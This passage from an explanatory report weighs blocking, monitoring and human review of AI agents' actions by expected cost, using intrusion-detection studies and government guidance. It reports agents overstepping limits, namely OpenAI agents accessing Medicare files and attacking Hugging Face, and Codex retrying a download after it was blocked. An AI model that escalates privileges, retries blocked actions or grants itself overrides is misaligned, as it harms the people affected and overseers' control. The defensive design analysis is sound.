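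The calculation treats a 2% chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000. A small company that could not survive a $50,000 loss should block at a lower probability. *C* is also hard to estimate. Most wrong blocks only make an agent retry, but frequent blocks may lead users to turn off the checks, and that effect doesn't show up in any single action.

### Studies of when to respond to an alarm

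Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a similar comparison to decide how to set a detector and when to act on its alarms. Their formula, which they first published in 2001, uses the detector's false-positive rate α, the share of intrusions it misses β, and a cost ratio *R*. The ratio is the cost of ignoring an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. The expected cost per case, in units of one false response, is:

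min{*Rβp*, (1 − α)(1 − *p*)} + min{*R*(1 − β)*p*, α(1 − *p*)}

The first term covers cases without an alarm, and the second covers cases with one. In each, the operator ignores the case or responds to it, whichever has the lower expected loss. The policy with the lowest expected loss can therefore be to ignore an alarm, or to respond when there is none.

Ulvila and Gaffney applied the formula to a detector similar to one from DARPA's 1998 test, with *R* set at 500. They found that the operator should respond to the alarms if the share of attempts that are intrusions is between about one in 15 million and 0.71%. Below that range, the operator should ignore every alarm, and above it, the operator should treat every attempt as an intrusion.

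The upper limit is consistent with the blocking threshold above. When *L* is 500 times *C*, the threshold is 1/501, or 0.2%. At its most sensitive setting, the detector misses 28% of intrusions. If 0.71% of all attempts are intrusions, then about 0.2% of the attempts that raise no alarm are intrusions, so even those attempts are worth blocking.

In the DARPA test, 43 of 660,000 sessions in one day were intrusion attempts. The best setting for that base rate had a false-positive rate of 0.015% and caught 72% of intrusions. Only about 24% of its alarms would be real, but responding to every alarm would still be the cheapest policy. Axelsson's concern that people would stop trusting such alarms matters much less when the response is an automatic block.

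Ulvila and Gaffney assume that every response is immediate and effective, and that the operator can estimate the costs. They note, however, that companies are reluctant to share such figures, and recommend that each organisation analyse its own.

Attackers may also change their behaviour in response to a detector. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005) models this and finds that a detector benefits a company, by deterring hackers, only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value that depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. Below that value, the detector can leave the company worse off than having none, unless the company configures it optimally.

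Deterrence could work on a person who is thinking of misusing an agent, but it is less likely to work on an overeager agent that doesn't treat its action as a violation. A company that buys a detector mainly to deter misuse may therefore benefit less from it if most of its incidents are overeager actions or honest mistakes.

An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) calculates how long to wait, given that few users are hackers. The best policy is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler one. In simulations, it did better than several common rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

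In the invented fleet, a single alert leaves the odds of an escalation at about 1 to 56. A second, independent alert in the same session would raise them to about 16 to 1. False alerts often cluster, so the real increase would probably be smaller. Waiting for a second alert is also risky, because each agent in the fleet averages one action every 17 seconds and could take about 35 more in ten minutes. That may be acceptable if the agent is reading files one at a time, but an agent can also delete a database in a single call.

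### How delay reduces the value of a review

Detection can take weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

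By August, the agent had already opened the Medicare files, so OpenAI could only investigate what had happened to the contents and warn the people affected. The dates alone don't show how much harm an earlier response would have prevented.

In the cost comparison, delay reduces *r*. As another invented example, suppose an outage has stopped an online shop from taking orders, and an agent tries to switch the shop to a backup server. There is a 2% chance that the backup has outdated prices, which would cost the shop $5,000 in underpriced orders. Wrongly blocking the switch would prolong the outage and cost $2,000. A review costs $15, as before.

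| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Block | $1,960 |
| Allow without review | $100 |
| Allow, with a review that recovers 90% of the loss | $25 |
| Allow, with a review too late to recover anything | $115 |

A prompt review is the cheapest option because it lets the shop reopen and catches the wrong prices before many customers have ordered. A late review costs more than no review. As with checking an alert, review is worthwhile only when *prL* > *k*, so here it must recover at least 15% of the loss.

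The formula includes only the loss from one action, so it undervalues late reviews. Even a review that recovers nothing may reveal that the agent still holds a credential it shouldn't have, or that a rule has a gap, and someone can then prevent the next incident.

### Emergencies and unpredictable work

Blocking is expensive for the online shop. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argues that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In his example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and finds that a configuration change has stopped the printer from working. The employee knows how to fix it but has no permission to edit the configuration file, and the administrator isn't there.

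Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules forbid; and questionable ones, which may be legitimate but need rights the user doesn't normally have. He proposes "optimistic" access control, which blocks dangerous actions but allows and records questionable ones. An administrator later reverses any that were unjustified.

This requires a certified procedure for reversing each permitted operation and an uneditable log of everything needed for the reversal. Only an administrator can decide which users may perform which operations. Povey built a prototype for Unix called tudo, which could undo changes to files.

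Povey thinks strict rules suit finance because the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit of flexibility. In health care, a delay may do more harm than an action that someone has to reverse later. He expects most organisations to use both approaches.

Hospitals and other organisations often call an emergency override "break-the-glass" access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes the underlying trade-off, in which too little access stops people from doing their jobs and too much risks security breaches.

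Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)* makes a more radical case for acting after the fact. It claims that 40 years of experience show that "access control doesn't work", because its job is to refuse things. Retroactive security only has to deal with what happened, rather than everything that might. This argument is strong when people can reverse the damage or hold someone responsible, but much weaker for an agent that can destroy a database or publish customer records within seconds.

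Povey's approach also assumes that users generally behave appropriately, rarely need the override and cause only damage an administrator can repair. The assumption of rare need may not hold for agents. Given how models in ToolPrivBench reacted to temporary errors, an agent that could grant itself an override might do so whenever a tool was briefly unavailable.

A company could instead require a person on call to approve any override the agent requests. The override should cover only the actions the emergency requires and expire soon afterwards. Someone should review it while any damage can still be undone. If agents need the same override every week, the company should write a normal rule for it.

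Watching is also useful when nobody can list the agent's needs in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when an agent's required actions may not be fully predictable. For example, a coding agent investigating a fault may need logs from a service nobody expected to be involved.

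One approach is to let the agent take low-impact, reversible actions during a trial, block irreversible ones, and then use the record of the trial to write narrower rules. As with a baseline, someone has to check the record for overreach before the rules are written.

### How blocking makes alerts more informative

Blocking an action can also make detection easier. Suppose the fleet's agents assign administrator roles 1,000 times a day for legitimate reasons and twice for harmful ones. An alert on every assignment would have a precision of 0.2%.

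The company then bars agents from assigning the role directly and routes legitimate requests through a separate service that checks for an approved ticket. If agents still try the forbidden call by mistake five times a day and the two harmful attempts continue, precision rises to 29% (two of seven attempts), and all seven attempts fail.

This works only if legitimate attempts become rare. In the Sophos data, OpenAI's Codex kept trying to download Python after the security software had blocked the download. If agents still need a forbidden action and don't know about the approved route, most blocked attempts will be legitimate. The company should tell agents about the approved route or remove the old tool from their tool list.

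Ulvila and Gaffney calculated the value of adding a hypothetical second detector that never raises a false alarm, catches 30% of intrusions and makes its errors independently of the first. At the base rate from the DARPA test, adding it lowered the expected cost, measured in false responses, from about 0.009 to 0.0065 per session. A rule against an action that no legitimate task requires is close to such a detector, because nearly every attempt deserves attention.

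But blocking can make the remaining escalations harder to find. Suppose new rules make the company safer by stopping 15 of the fleet's 20 daily escalations. The detector catches 90% of the five that the rules still permit and raises about 1,000 false alerts, as before, so its precision (the share of alerts that are real) falls from 1.8% to about 0.4%.

A company should reconsider its alert thresholds whenever it changes its access rules. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, who studied firewalls together with intrusion detectors, similarly stress that how a company configures one security technology affects how it should configure the others. Detection can also improve the access rules. For instance, if a log shows that an agent completed an action the rules should have blocked, someone can find and close the gap.

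### Official guidance

Government guidance recommends both prevention and monitoring but contains little on how to choose between them for a particular action. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The US agency, CISA (2026), lists privilege escalation among the risks that prompted the guidance.

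According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A later notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring and detailed logs.

The focus on serious errors agrees with the expected-cost comparison, in which a large *L* favours blocking. The advice is less useful for deciding how often to ask a person. A coding agent may connect to outside servers many times an hour, too often for anyone to consider each connection carefully. With a list of permitted servers, a person would need to check only the unusual connections.

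Human approval is valuable only if the approver usually notices harmful requests. Suppose a person has to approve the database deletion in advance, at $15 per request. If the approver caught only 13.6% of harmful requests, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the expected cost would be $879. If the approver caught 99%, it would be $25. A fixed block would still be cheaper at $4.90, unless a wrong block cost more than about $26, in which case the approver who caught 99% would be cheaper.

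NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues mostly pose questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link its actions to a person's approval. They propose to give agents identities that access systems can distinguish from people's, link those identities to the users who delegated the work, and track where prompts and data came from. The project would cover agents inside companies first and external agents from untrusted sources later.

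They are considering existing standards for most of this. OAuth would handle permissions. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, could give agents cryptographic identities. Another candidate is Next Generation Access Control, a standard for attribute-based rules that can update permissions in response to events.

Booth and colleagues plan to produce a practical guide with example systems. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the responses on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". NIST is still accepting comments, but the page lists no finished guide, so companies have to decide for themselves which actions to block.

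### Choosing a control

The table applies the cost comparison to common types of action. The right choice for a company also depends on its own costs and on whether its permissions can control these actions separately.

| Type of action | Example | Suitable control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and outside the agent's job | An invoice agent deletes a production database | Block it every time and alert on any attempt | The loss is large and legitimate attempts are rare |
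| High-impact, but sometimes necessary | An agent assigns an administrator role | Hold it until a person approves the exact role and account | A permanent block would stop necessary work |
| Sends confidential data outside the company | An agent emails customer records | Block it except for approved recipients | Nobody can reliably recall the data |
| Cheap and easy to reverse | An agent edits a file under version control | Allow it and keep the history | Reviewing every edit costs more than the mistakes |
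| Reversible, but more harmful with time | An agent changes prices in an online shop | Allow it within set limits and check it automatically within minutes | A prompt check can recover most of the loss |
| Urgent and hard to foresee | An agent switches a failing service to a backup | Grant a temporary override and review it promptly | A wrong block prolongs the emergency |
| Permitted, but suspicious in some contexts | A support agent reads customer records | Limit access to the current case and watch for unusual use | Access rules alone can't establish the purpose |
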